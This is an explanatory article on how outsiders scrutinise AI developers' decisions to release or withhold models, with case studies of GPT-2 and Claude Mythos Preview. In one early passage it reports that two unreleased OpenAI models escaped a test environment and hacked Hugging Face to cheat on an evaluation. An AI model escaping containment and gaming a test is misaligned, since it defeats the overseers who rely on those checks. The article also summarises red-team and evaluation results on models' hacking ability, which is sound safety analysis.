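# Public Scrutiny of AI Developers' Reasons for Releasing or Withholding Models

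## Ways of releasing a model, and what it means to demand reasons

After a company trains an AI model, it has to make a release decision, which settles who may use the model, in what form, when and under what conditions. Developers such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) decide this largely by themselves. But researchers, customers, rival firms, campaigners, journalists, legislators and the companies' own staff ask why a model came out so early, or why it has not come out at all, and many doubt the answers. Their questions can change the decision. Sometimes they change only what the developer says about it, which is harder to see from outside.

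In late November 2026 the questions concerned models that almost nobody outside the companies had used. On November 24, Madison Mills of Axios (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and there was debate about reserving future models for internal use. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Two dozen unnamed sources are good evidence that the debate exists but poor evidence of how many employees take each side, and the article gives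 no figure beyond "many".

OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. An incident from earlier in the year supports the point. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) recalled that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to cheat on an evaluation. According to Mills, these models had not been released. Since unreleased models can also do harm, developers need to justify withholding too, which means keeping a finished model or part of it from the general public, temporarily or permanently.

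### From fully closed to fully open

Developers have more choices than "open" and "closed", the two options public argument tends to focus on. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the publicly known systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of release.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example, as first announced |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access, and perhaps no knowledge that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
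| Staged release | Weaker versions first, or wider access step by step, while the developer watches for harm | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted access | Use through a website or app on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| API access | A connection through which their own software can send the model requests | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, the learned numbers that make the model work | Meta's OPT-175B |
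| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The last two levels both involve open weights: anyone with enough hardware can run the model and alter it. (Some developers restrict even downloads to approved users, though recipients can pass the files on.)

The six levels differ in kind. Staging is a matter of timing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, leaves it out of its own seven-level list and treats it as a strategy. Restricted access, where only chosen users get the model, can apply at several levels. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to just over 40 organisations in April 2026 because of hacking risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and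 Ovadya (2019) offer a cleaner scheme, asking what a developer releases, when, and to whom. The answers can differ for parts of the same model, so anyone who asks whether a model was "released" may need to say which part. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly while at first limiting the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

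Releasing a model more openly makes outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. Solaiman argues that more closed releases leave more power with the few organisations that can afford to build such systems. The level of openness is also only a rough guide to who can use a model. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that running even a compressed version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight high-end processors, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. A closed model with a good chat interface may reach far more people, including malicious ones with little technical skill.

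### What a developer cannot take back

A developer can later release a model it has withheld, but it cannot withdraw weights it has published. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the dividing line at the point where weights become downloadable. Before then, the developer can update safety filters, monitor use, cut off a user or shut down the whole service, but it can do none of this to copies that other people have downloaded.

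OpenAI acknowledged the difference when it published open weights of its own in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Before the release, OpenAI staff simulated such an attack by fine-tuning the larger model (training it further on selected material) for biological and cyber misuse. An internal advisory group concluded that even these versions stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold. OpenAI also considered the marginal risk and judged that the release would not add much to the biological capabilities of existing open models.

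Microsoft published the model WizardLM 2 and promptly deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) recounts that by then other people had downloaded and reshared it, under a licence that Microsoft could not retract. Hosting platforms can take copies down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though it does not stop motivated ones.

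A developer in doubt should not always wait, because waiting also causes losses that cannot be undone, such as the months in which a laboratory or a small firm had no model to work with. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that holding back may prevent little if another group is about to build and release the same thing, although a delay can still give defenders time to prepare. A closed model can also leak. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

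People who agree that releasing open weights is irreversible can also disagree about whether that is good or bad. As Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarised the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats the loss of control as the danger of open weights, while their supporters regard it as the strength because no single company can then decide who uses a model or how.

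### Why developers release or hold back

A developer's stated reason is the justification it gives in public. Behind a release decision there may be any of these considerations, and most of them can pull either way:

- The model might help people attack computer systems or build weapons. The same ability may help defenders, who then have a claim to get it first.
- The filters and monitoring that would make the model acceptable may not be ready.
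- The law may require tests or documents before a release. Governments also ask without a statute: Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, reported such a request over security concerns about GPT-5.6.
- Serving a hosted model ties up processors with every request. Publishing the weights passes that bill to the users.
- A release wins customers. Withholding keeps methods from competitors and leaves the developer as the only one with the tool.
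- Investors, recruits and the press may admire caution, or they may take it for weakness.
- The decision sets a precedent. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that people who expect far more dangerous systems soon have grounds to build habits of restraint early, whether or not current models need them. A developer might equally publish a model to keep openness the norm.

Astra shows how such reasons overlap. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the model's release because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its own safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it said the model had reached that level in cybersecurity and announced the broad release with the limit for trusted testers. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had to persuade Wall Street that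 they were growing and governments that their models were tolerable. A broad release with the most dangerous part held back suits security, revenue and reputation at once. The reporting does not show that the share sale shaped the plan, but it could have mattered even if the model was dangerous.

A stated reason can be true but incomplete. Suppose a developer withholds a model both because it is dangerous and because processors are short, and either reason alone would have been enough. If the developer cites only the danger, it tells the truth but omits the shortage. Asking what the developer would have done had the stated reason not applied is therefore more useful than asking whether the reason was safety or money.

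Outsiders can be wrong to accept the risk of misuse as a developer's real reason for withholding something. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property alongside misuse as reasons for withholding training code and technical detail, and Whittlestone and Ovadya want institutions that would stop laboratories from using misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Outsiders can also be wrong to assume that an unreleased model is dangerous. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that it used heavily for coding and other internal work and had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). That may fully explain why it kept the model internal, though it still benefited from a tool its competitors lacked.

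### Who can call a developer to account

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the definition of accountability that best fits these disputes. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which is a particular person or body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, had European public bodies in mind. AI developers are usually private companies, and some parts of the definition fit them better than others.

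So many people are involved in a decision that outsiders struggle to find out who made it, and they commonly hold the organisation or its chief responsible for all of it. The employees who spoke to Axios disagreed with one another and with their executives, so "the company's reason" may be a compromise that no individual there holds.

The obligation to explain can be formal, informal or self-imposed. AI developers' formal obligations are limited. Zhang notes that California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require developers to disclose or document how they manage risks, and that governments have mostly enforced transparency without prescribing particular safeguards. Bovens argues that transparency alone is not accountability, because publishing information does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. A public launch announcement does not meet his standard unless someone can question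 it and impose consequences based on the answer.

How much an answer matters depends on who asks.

| Who asks | What they can demand | Consequences they command |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Test results, methods, access for their own tests | Published criticism, lost scientific standing |
| Users | Access, reliability, notice of changes | Taking their custom elsewhere |
| Rivals | Equal standards, proof of claims | A competing release, lobbying for rules |
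| Campaigners | A public commitment to release or to withhold | Protest, boycott, bad publicity |
| Journalists | Comment, interviews, confirmation of leaks | Exposure |
| Legislators | Testimony and documents | New laws, compulsory process |
| Staff | Internal evidence, a hearing before the decision | Resignation, disclosure |

Only the legislators in this table can compel an answer. Bovens doubts that dealings with interest groups and the public always amount to full accountability, since these groups often lack any power to judge and sanction. But they can turn to someone who has that power, as an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone reports to a parliament that can. Employees did something similar in November 2026. They had the facts but no authority over the release, so they talked to a reporter. Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that by the next day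 Senator Mark Kelly was demanding safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders was demanding a pause in advanced AI development. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly. Staff can also act alone. In February, some had already resigned in protest or gone public, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

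Some questioners have a stake in the answer. Closed-model companies stand to gain from tougher scrutiny of open weights, and David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest firms from competition. Shareholders also have a stake, and Anthropic gained new ones when it listed in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, noted that the stock had fallen below its first-day price within about a week. A questioner's stake justifies checking their evidence but not ignoring it.

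Bovens uses the term "the problem of many eyes" for situations in which each forum applies its own standard. A security researcher may praise a restriction that a start-up founder condemns. Almost any release decision will anger someone, so anger alone is weak evidence that the decision was bad.

Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, but it also affects future conduct because actors anticipate being judged and adjust. This anticipation matters a great deal for open weights. Questions about a withheld model can change the developer's decision for as long as the model stays withheld, but once the weights are published, questions can have influenced the release only if the developer expected them and acted beforehand.

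### Scrutiny that informs and scrutiny that distorts

Bovens writes that one purpose of accountability is learning, because it confronts officials with information about their own performance and makes them reflect on it. He also warns that overly rigorous control can turn an agency into a rule-obsessed bureaucracy. Scrutiny of AI developers can similarly inform a decision by bringing evidence or arguments into it. It can also distort the decision, or the stated reasons for it, by influencing them in other ways, such as through fear of ridicule or the wish for praise.

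Scrutiny can inform a release decision or distort it, as two invented cases show. In the first, a developer is about to publish the weights of a medical model when a hospital pharmacist shows that the model confuses two drugs with similar names. This informs the developer's decision, and it postpones the release to correct the problem. In the second, a developer is holding back a voice-cloning model because the hidden marker that identifies fake recordings does not work yet. Commentators call the company timid for a week, and their criticism distorts its decision by pushing it to release the model, even though nobody has offered anything new about the marker.

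Whether public scrutiny informs or distorts a decision does not depend on whether it pushes the developer towards releasing or withholding the model. Proof that free tools already clone voices just as well would have informed a decision to release, and a boycott threat with no argument about harm could distort a decision to withhold. Nor does it depend on how politely people ask. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions is what motivates organisations to look for their own errors, so a hostile campaign may be the only reason a developer reads the pharmacist's letter. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine the developer giving the same facts and arguments its full attention with no public pressure. If it would still have made the same decision and given the same reasons, the pressure only made it consider the evidence. Otherwise, the pressure distorted the decision by leading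 to an outcome or stated reasons that the evidence alone would not have produced.

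## How outside reactions shaped the release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld its strongest version for nine months. During that time, other researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and built copies of the model, and several groups held back their own models to match OpenAI's schedule.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, reconstructs the episode, which was the first attempt he knew of to change how AI researchers share their work because of its risks. Shevlane held 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021 and collected thousands of tweets. The interviews also cover two later cases, the release of GPT-3 and a new ethics review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He found many interviewees by emailing conference authors in bulk. Most never replied, and he suspects that those who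 did cared more than usual about risk or publication. He had little access to OpenAI's internal workings, and his account of its motives relies on a few employees, chiefly one he calls Cameron, who was looking back from 2020. Shevlane joined DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, after drafting the thesis but before making his last additions. His interviews are good evidence of how people argued and what they remembered, but not of how many researchers held each view.

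### What OpenAI's staff had in mind

GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story that included a biologist from the University of La Paz. It also made mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

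Debate about withholding such a model had already begun. In a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, OpenAI staff and their co-authors asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons. In its charter that year, OpenAI predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. One of the report's authors, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that publication norms were easier to talk about than to act on.

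OpenAI's staff spent much of 2018 trying the model out. Cameron recalled them wondering whether they had made "deep fakes for text" and whether to worry about it. Some people told Cameron not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. The model kept improving with training. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted samples to colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, and they became much more alarmed.

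They also wanted to set a precedent. Cameron and a colleague whom Shevlane calls Robin both described the decision as partly symbolic. Cameron argued that progress would speed up, and that a field with no practice in withholding anything would not be ready to start in five years, when it would matter. Cameron expected the gesture to be poorly received and said that nobody at OpenAI had been naive about it.

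A competitor provided the last push. In January 2019 Google researchers published a blog post about a related method and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded that Google was about to discuss the same ability publicly, and would not do so as a warning. "We should try and frame this," Cameron remembered thinking. OpenAI also had a practical reason to go first, because it could not delay the spread of something another laboratory had already released.

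By this account, outsiders influenced the decision before any of them had seen the model. OpenAI went ahead even though it expected ridicule, and it wanted to announce the model on its own terms because Google might speak first.

### The announcement and the complaints

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. The company said it was withholding the larger models, the training data and the training code because it was concerned that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. Its examples were misleading news, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. It released a model less than a tenth the size of the largest, along with code for generating text. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure that the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could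 reproduce the model, but argued that the delay would initially limit how many groups could publish an equivalent and would give the field time to talk.

The announcement includes two of the motives that Cameron described, the worry about misuse and the wish to set a precedent, but not the wish to act before Google did. The stated reasons were therefore incomplete, and critics who suspected OpenAI of trying to control the story were partly right, though they had no way to confirm it.

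A day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop methods that such models use, described the reaction in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He reported that the public was amazed and concerned, while the response from academics who study language processing was largely negative. These academics held that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. OpenAI was moving away from non-profit status and raising capital in 2019, which made a selfish motive easy to believe.

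Others called the decision futile. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Howard estimated what this would cost. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which eight processors had taken a month to train, so eighty processors might train GPT-2 in a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with false starts. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors for around $20,000.

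Howard drew two conclusions from the cost of replicating the model. It gave everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, which he welcomed. But it would not stop a foreign government from running a disinformation campaign, and it would keep the model from small organisations that might build defences or at least learn what such a model could do. He made the case for releasing the model, partly because he had seen so little thoughtful argument on that side, but ended by writing that he did not know whether OpenAI should do it. His scrutiny was informative in a strict sense, because OpenAI had given no estimate of the replication cost and he supplied one that anybody could check.

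Researchers also resented the order in which people got access. OpenAI had briefed a handful of journalists in advance, and some scientists complained that reporters could try the model before they could. Academic researchers normally share a model with one another, and the rest of the world can download it too. Shevlane observes that OpenAI had reversed this, so that researchers would get the larger models only when OpenAI thought it safe for everyone to have them. Many took this as an insult. They also argued that a single laboratory cannot explore everything a large model can do, so thousands of outside researchers would find its dangers sooner.

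Robin answered that AI researchers could help a great deal with detecting machine-written text but had no idea how somebody might use such text to topple a government in East Africa, which was a question for disinformation experts. In May 2019 OpenAI began sharing the larger models with selected partners, while everyone else had to wait. It eventually named four university groups, which studied how readily people believe generated text, how extremists might use it, what biases it contains and how well software can detect it.

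In the May update, OpenAI also called its approach "staged release" for the first time. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again within six months. The reactions may have helped turn a partial release into a staged one, or OpenAI may have planned the stages all along. In the update, OpenAI mentioned outside experts' views among many factors, and said more plainly that the number of groups able to build such models had affected its decision.

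### Why a warning sounded like a boast

Some critics said that OpenAI was exaggerating its achievement, and Shevlane suggests why a safety warning provoked this response. A laboratory that withholds a model has to argue that the model can do something both dangerous and new, because withholding an ability that everyone already has would achieve nothing. But scientists also earn credit for novelty, so people hear a claim to have built something new and dangerous as a claim to a breakthrough.

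University researchers were ready to dispute OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. AI research advances in small steps across many papers, and they already felt that company laboratories used better marketing to collect more than their share of citations. One researcher pointed out on Twitter that GPT-2 had improved on the previous best result in a standard test of word prediction by only 0.8 points, and added sarcastically that it was therefore dangerous. The figure was right, as OpenAI had reported a score of 17.48 against an earlier record of 18.3, where lower is better. The tweet was a fair reply to a claim of scientific credit but a weak reply to the warning, since a small gain on a test can go with a large change in how convincing the text is to a reader.

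Howard agreed that GPT-2 contained no great technical advance, but he thought the academics had missed the point, because people outside the field cared about what the model could now do to them.

The need to show that GPT-2 posed a new risk also narrowed the discussion of harm. Shevlane notes that governments could use large language models to monitor what people write, but that GPT-2 was at best slightly better for this than BERT, a model Google had already published. OpenAI could not justify withholding GPT-2 on that ground, so it talked about text generation, where the marginal risk was easiest to see. A debate about whether to release one model can therefore leave out a danger that the whole field increases gradually.

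Shevlane bases his explanation on his reading of interviews, tweets and blog posts, and he did not measure how many critics were thinking about credit. But the explanation does account for how the same people could both call the model unremarkable and accuse OpenAI of showing off.

### A student who changed his mind

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate in Germany who admired hackers and distrusted authority. He saw OpenAI's decision as a large organisation hoarding information out of greed, and he set out to rebuild the full model. He told Shevlane that the secrecy was part of the attraction, because OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth and it was "much cooler to do something scary". He worked on the project for roughly 200 hours, and Google lent him computing power that he valued at about $43,000. He thought most people with undergraduate training in AI could have done the same with that equipment.

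On June 6, 2019, Leahy announced the project and his plan to publish the weights, and invited anyone who disagreed to persuade him. He thought most of the people who wrote to him favoured publishing. He had also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and two or so of the scientists behind GPT-2. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, citing Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea, and did not reproach Leahy for his plan. After the call, Leahy was more worried about the harm but still inclined to publish.

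Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris told him that releasing this model would probably do little damage, but that laboratories might one day build systems that really were dangerous, and by then they would need to have a norm of not rushing to publish. He said OpenAI's delay was a first attempt to establish that norm, and Leahy was about to become the famous example of someone who broke it. Leahy agreed at once, and on June 13 he announced that he would not release the model.

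He described the existing norm to Shevlane as "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and said that he had been part of the problem. This norm puts pressure on researchers to release models regardless of their merits. A researcher who is unsure whether a model is safe faces mockery only for waiting, so even a field full of people with doubts may publish nearly everything.

Scrutiny seems to have informed Leahy's reversal, since he asked for arguments and one persuaded him to act against the wishes of most of his correspondents. But he greatly admired MIRI and was pleased that OpenAI's staff had taken him seriously, so who made the argument may also have influenced him. His copy was also much weaker than the original, so he gave up little by withholding it, and nobody can tell whether he would have withheld a good one. He did not turn against open publication in general. By the time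 of The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038*, he was a principal of EleutherAI, the group behind the fully open GPT-J.

### Those who followed and those who did not

Meanwhile, other groups were deciding what to do with similar models. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The reasons given for six groups' choices, either by the groups themselves or by others, come mostly from Shevlane's interviews.

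| Group | What it did in 2019 | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Withheld its large GPT-2 model | An employee thought that publishing first would be unfair to OpenAI, whose work the company had borrowed |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Withheld the largest version of Grover, a writer of fake news, until September, but sent it to researchers who asked | The lead author thought it safe but did not want to "rub people the wrong way" |
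| AI21 | Published only a small version of its model | Respect for OpenAI's staff, although the company thought they overrated the danger |
| NVIDIA | Published training code for a model five times the size of GPT-2, but not the weights | Fear of bad press, according to Cameron |
| Two graduate students at Brown University | Published OpenGPT-2, a full-size copy | To show how easy copying was, and to give researchers a model to study |
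| Salesforce | Published CTRL, a slightly larger model that was easier to steer | Reproducible science, and help for researchers working on defences |

None of the four groups that held back is recorded here as having done so because it judged its own model too dangerous. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's final report on the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) counted Grover as the work of a similarly cautious laboratory. But Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he thought withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them. Deference and fear of embarrassment led to the same behaviour as caution would have, and outsiders could not tell the difference. The motive hardly matters if the aim was only to gain time, but it matters a good deal if these decisions are cited as evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous.

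The NVIDIA case needs particular care because Cameron worked for OpenAI, not NVIDIA, and had an interest in believing that OpenAI had changed how the press treated such releases. Robin gave a simpler explanation. NVIDIA sells processors, so it gains when other people train large models, and the code was what mattered for that. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that a high-school student with the code and enough money could train such a model.

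Zellers and his colleagues built Grover because they could not get proper access to GPT-2. OpenAI had offered them a smaller version through a demonstration page, without the weights or the control over how it selected words that they needed for research on detection. They trained their own model to write fake news, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. They also adapted it into a detector, which Zellers took as proof that researchers with access produce defences. Shevlane is doubtful, since a detector helps only if platforms run it and readers want to know the result. OpenAI reported in August that existing detectors were accurate in the low to mid 90s per cent, while a useful one might need 99.9 per cent or more.

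The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it from OpenAI. They published their copy on August 22, two days after OpenAI released its second-largest version and noted that nobody had yet made a full-size model public. OpenAI's limits on access were thus one cause of the copying that weakened its policy. Giving more researchers access might have reduced the pressure to copy the model, but each additional person with the weights could have leaked them.

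Critics had been right that GPT-2 could be copied, but Google's cloud business made copying it much easier. Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all used Google's computers, at least partly for free. According to Gokaslan, Google wanted papers that would show off its processors, which for a time were the easiest to use for training a model like GPT-2. After Leahy drew attention, the Google team in charge asked the Brown students to publish quietly. The students used about $500,000 worth of computing, most of it wasted on later attempts that turned out worse than their first. Gokaslan thought a frugal person could do it for under $10,000.

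Salesforce made an effort to show that it had thought about its decision. Its researchers consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that was then working on publication norms, and wrote that the Partnership's experts had drawn on processes that reflect values from across society. One of those experts told Shevlane that the staff had given Salesforce a list of questions to consider, but had made no recommendation and had not consulted the Partnership's partner organisations. Salesforce kept its answers confidential. It could cite an outside body, but nobody outside the company could judge its reasoning, so it was hardly accountable by Bovens' definition.

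### The full release, and whether the caution was right

OpenAI published the 1.5-billion-parameter model in November 2019. Solaiman and colleagues explained that the company had found minimal evidence of misuse and had learned from beneficial uses, its partners and discussions about publication norms. They added that secrecy would no longer work because determined people could replicate the model anyway. Cameron confirmed to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Whatever the copiers intended, their models meant that publishing the original added less risk.

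Some of the research that OpenAI had commissioned weighed against release. In a Cornell study, 72 per cent of one group of readers found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of the generated articles. OpenAI wrote that such results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the second-largest version of GPT-2 in the same post. However, the Cornell researchers also found that larger models brought diminishing returns in fooling readers, which weakened the case for withholding the largest version, the only one still unreleased.

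Shevlane calls the policy a partial success, estimating that it delayed the point at which a malicious user could have downloaded something like the full GPT-2 by four to seven months. That is a longer delay than critics who had called the policy futile would have predicted, though shorter than the nine months that OpenAI withheld the model.

The finding of "minimal evidence of misuse" is narrower than it sounds, because OpenAI's staff looked for misuse on public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but these people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to the media attention that followed the announcement, so OpenAI's warning had probably drawn some would-be abusers to the subject. OpenAI conceded that it could not rule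 out misuse by governments and sophisticated criminals, who do not plan on public forums. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Even a complete record of those nine months could not settle whether OpenAI was right to wait. One would expect little misuse if the model was never dangerous, but also if the delay worked, since nobody could download the full model for most of that period. Misuse after the full release in November 2019 would be a better test of the danger, but OpenAI published its report on the day of that release, too early to measure it. A precaution can also be reasonable given what a developer knows at the time, even if the harm never comes.

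The argument that persuaded Leahy was about habits rather than GPT-2 itself, so it would still hold if GPT-2 were found to be harmless. That makes it hard to refute, but it can be tested against what laboratories did next. In early 2020 Microsoft withheld the weights of a model with 17 billion parameters, which Cameron attributed to concern about generated text. OpenAI quietly published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and then offered the model only through an API, which let far more researchers study it without receiving the weights. Robin described this as finishing what GPT-2 had left undone. The API was also OpenAI's first commercial product, so the new restraint coincided with a business reason to keep the weights.

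## When a warning of danger is taken for advertising

Anyone who calls a model too dangerous to release also calls it powerful. Researchers took the warning about GPT-2 as a bid for scientific credit. The overlap is closer in computer security, where a program that finds an unknown flaw in a web browser is useful both to the people who repair the browser and to the people who want to break into it, so a warning to the public can also attract software companies as customers. Investors hear the warning too. ScheerPost (2026) remarked that if a model could destroy the internet, maybe its creators deserve a trillion dollars. A frightened developer and a developer looking for attention could publish the same announcement, and a reader could not tell from the text alone which of them had written it.

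Anthropic put readers in that position on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public.

### Anthropic's reasons and its chosen users

Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, that it was withholding the model largely because of its cybersecurity skills. In tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) without human guidance in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic argued that this ability would help defenders but could also speed up attacks if everyone had it.

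Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. Because the decision was discretionary, outsiders could not compare the test results with a threshold in the rules or tell in advance when the withholding should end.

Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named the programme through which chosen users would get the model. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens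 (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic described in detail only flaws that the software's maintainers had fixed, since publishing the rest would have helped attackers. It therefore could not responsibly publish some of the strongest evidence for its warning.

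### Publicity, cost or caution

Many people suspected a publicity stunt. In *Anthropic's Mythos*, Trent (2026) argued that withholding a model keeps the Claude name in the headlines and makes people want the models they can buy. He allowed that the story could be anything from 80 per cent breakthrough and 20 per cent theatre to the reverse. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims made for language models, guessed in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the model was "probably not as bad as they say" and quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that outsiders could not evaluate it.

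Anthropic had something to gain from the attention. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had filed to go public by mid-June. But a company with a truly dangerous model would also have gained from the attention, so the motive fits both accounts of the announcement.

Another possible explanation is that Mythos Preview cost too much to serve to everybody. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Behold Mythos!* that when Anthropic released a related model to the public in June, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That is two fifths of the price of Mythos Preview, which is partly consistent with Anthropic having waited for its costs to fall. But these prices don't show what either model cost to run, or how many processors Anthropic had to spare in April. Even if Anthropic was short of processors, the model could still have been dangerous.

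Defenders of the decision to withhold Mythos Preview could cite the sales that Anthropic gave up, though these are weak evidence of sincerity. Economists call an act a costly signal when it is evidence of sincerity because an insincere party would find it too expensive. A firm that cared only about publicity might still have found withholding the model worthwhile. Free use costs a developer less than the list price, and Anthropic was supplying its best model to some of the largest software buyers in the world, who would later pay for it.

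Within ten days OpenAI made a similar announcement about a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it also kept from the general public. OpenAI may have noticed how much attention a warning could attract, or several laboratories may have reached the same level of skill at about the same time, as Anthropic had predicted they soon would.

### What the British government's testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, had early access to Mythos Preview. The law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out that AISI's task was to establish whether the model was a real step up in ability. AISI did not try to judge Anthropic's motives.

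The AI Security Institute published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete any of the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

Each of these exercises tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attack combines many steps. AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling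 Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary computing parts of that network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

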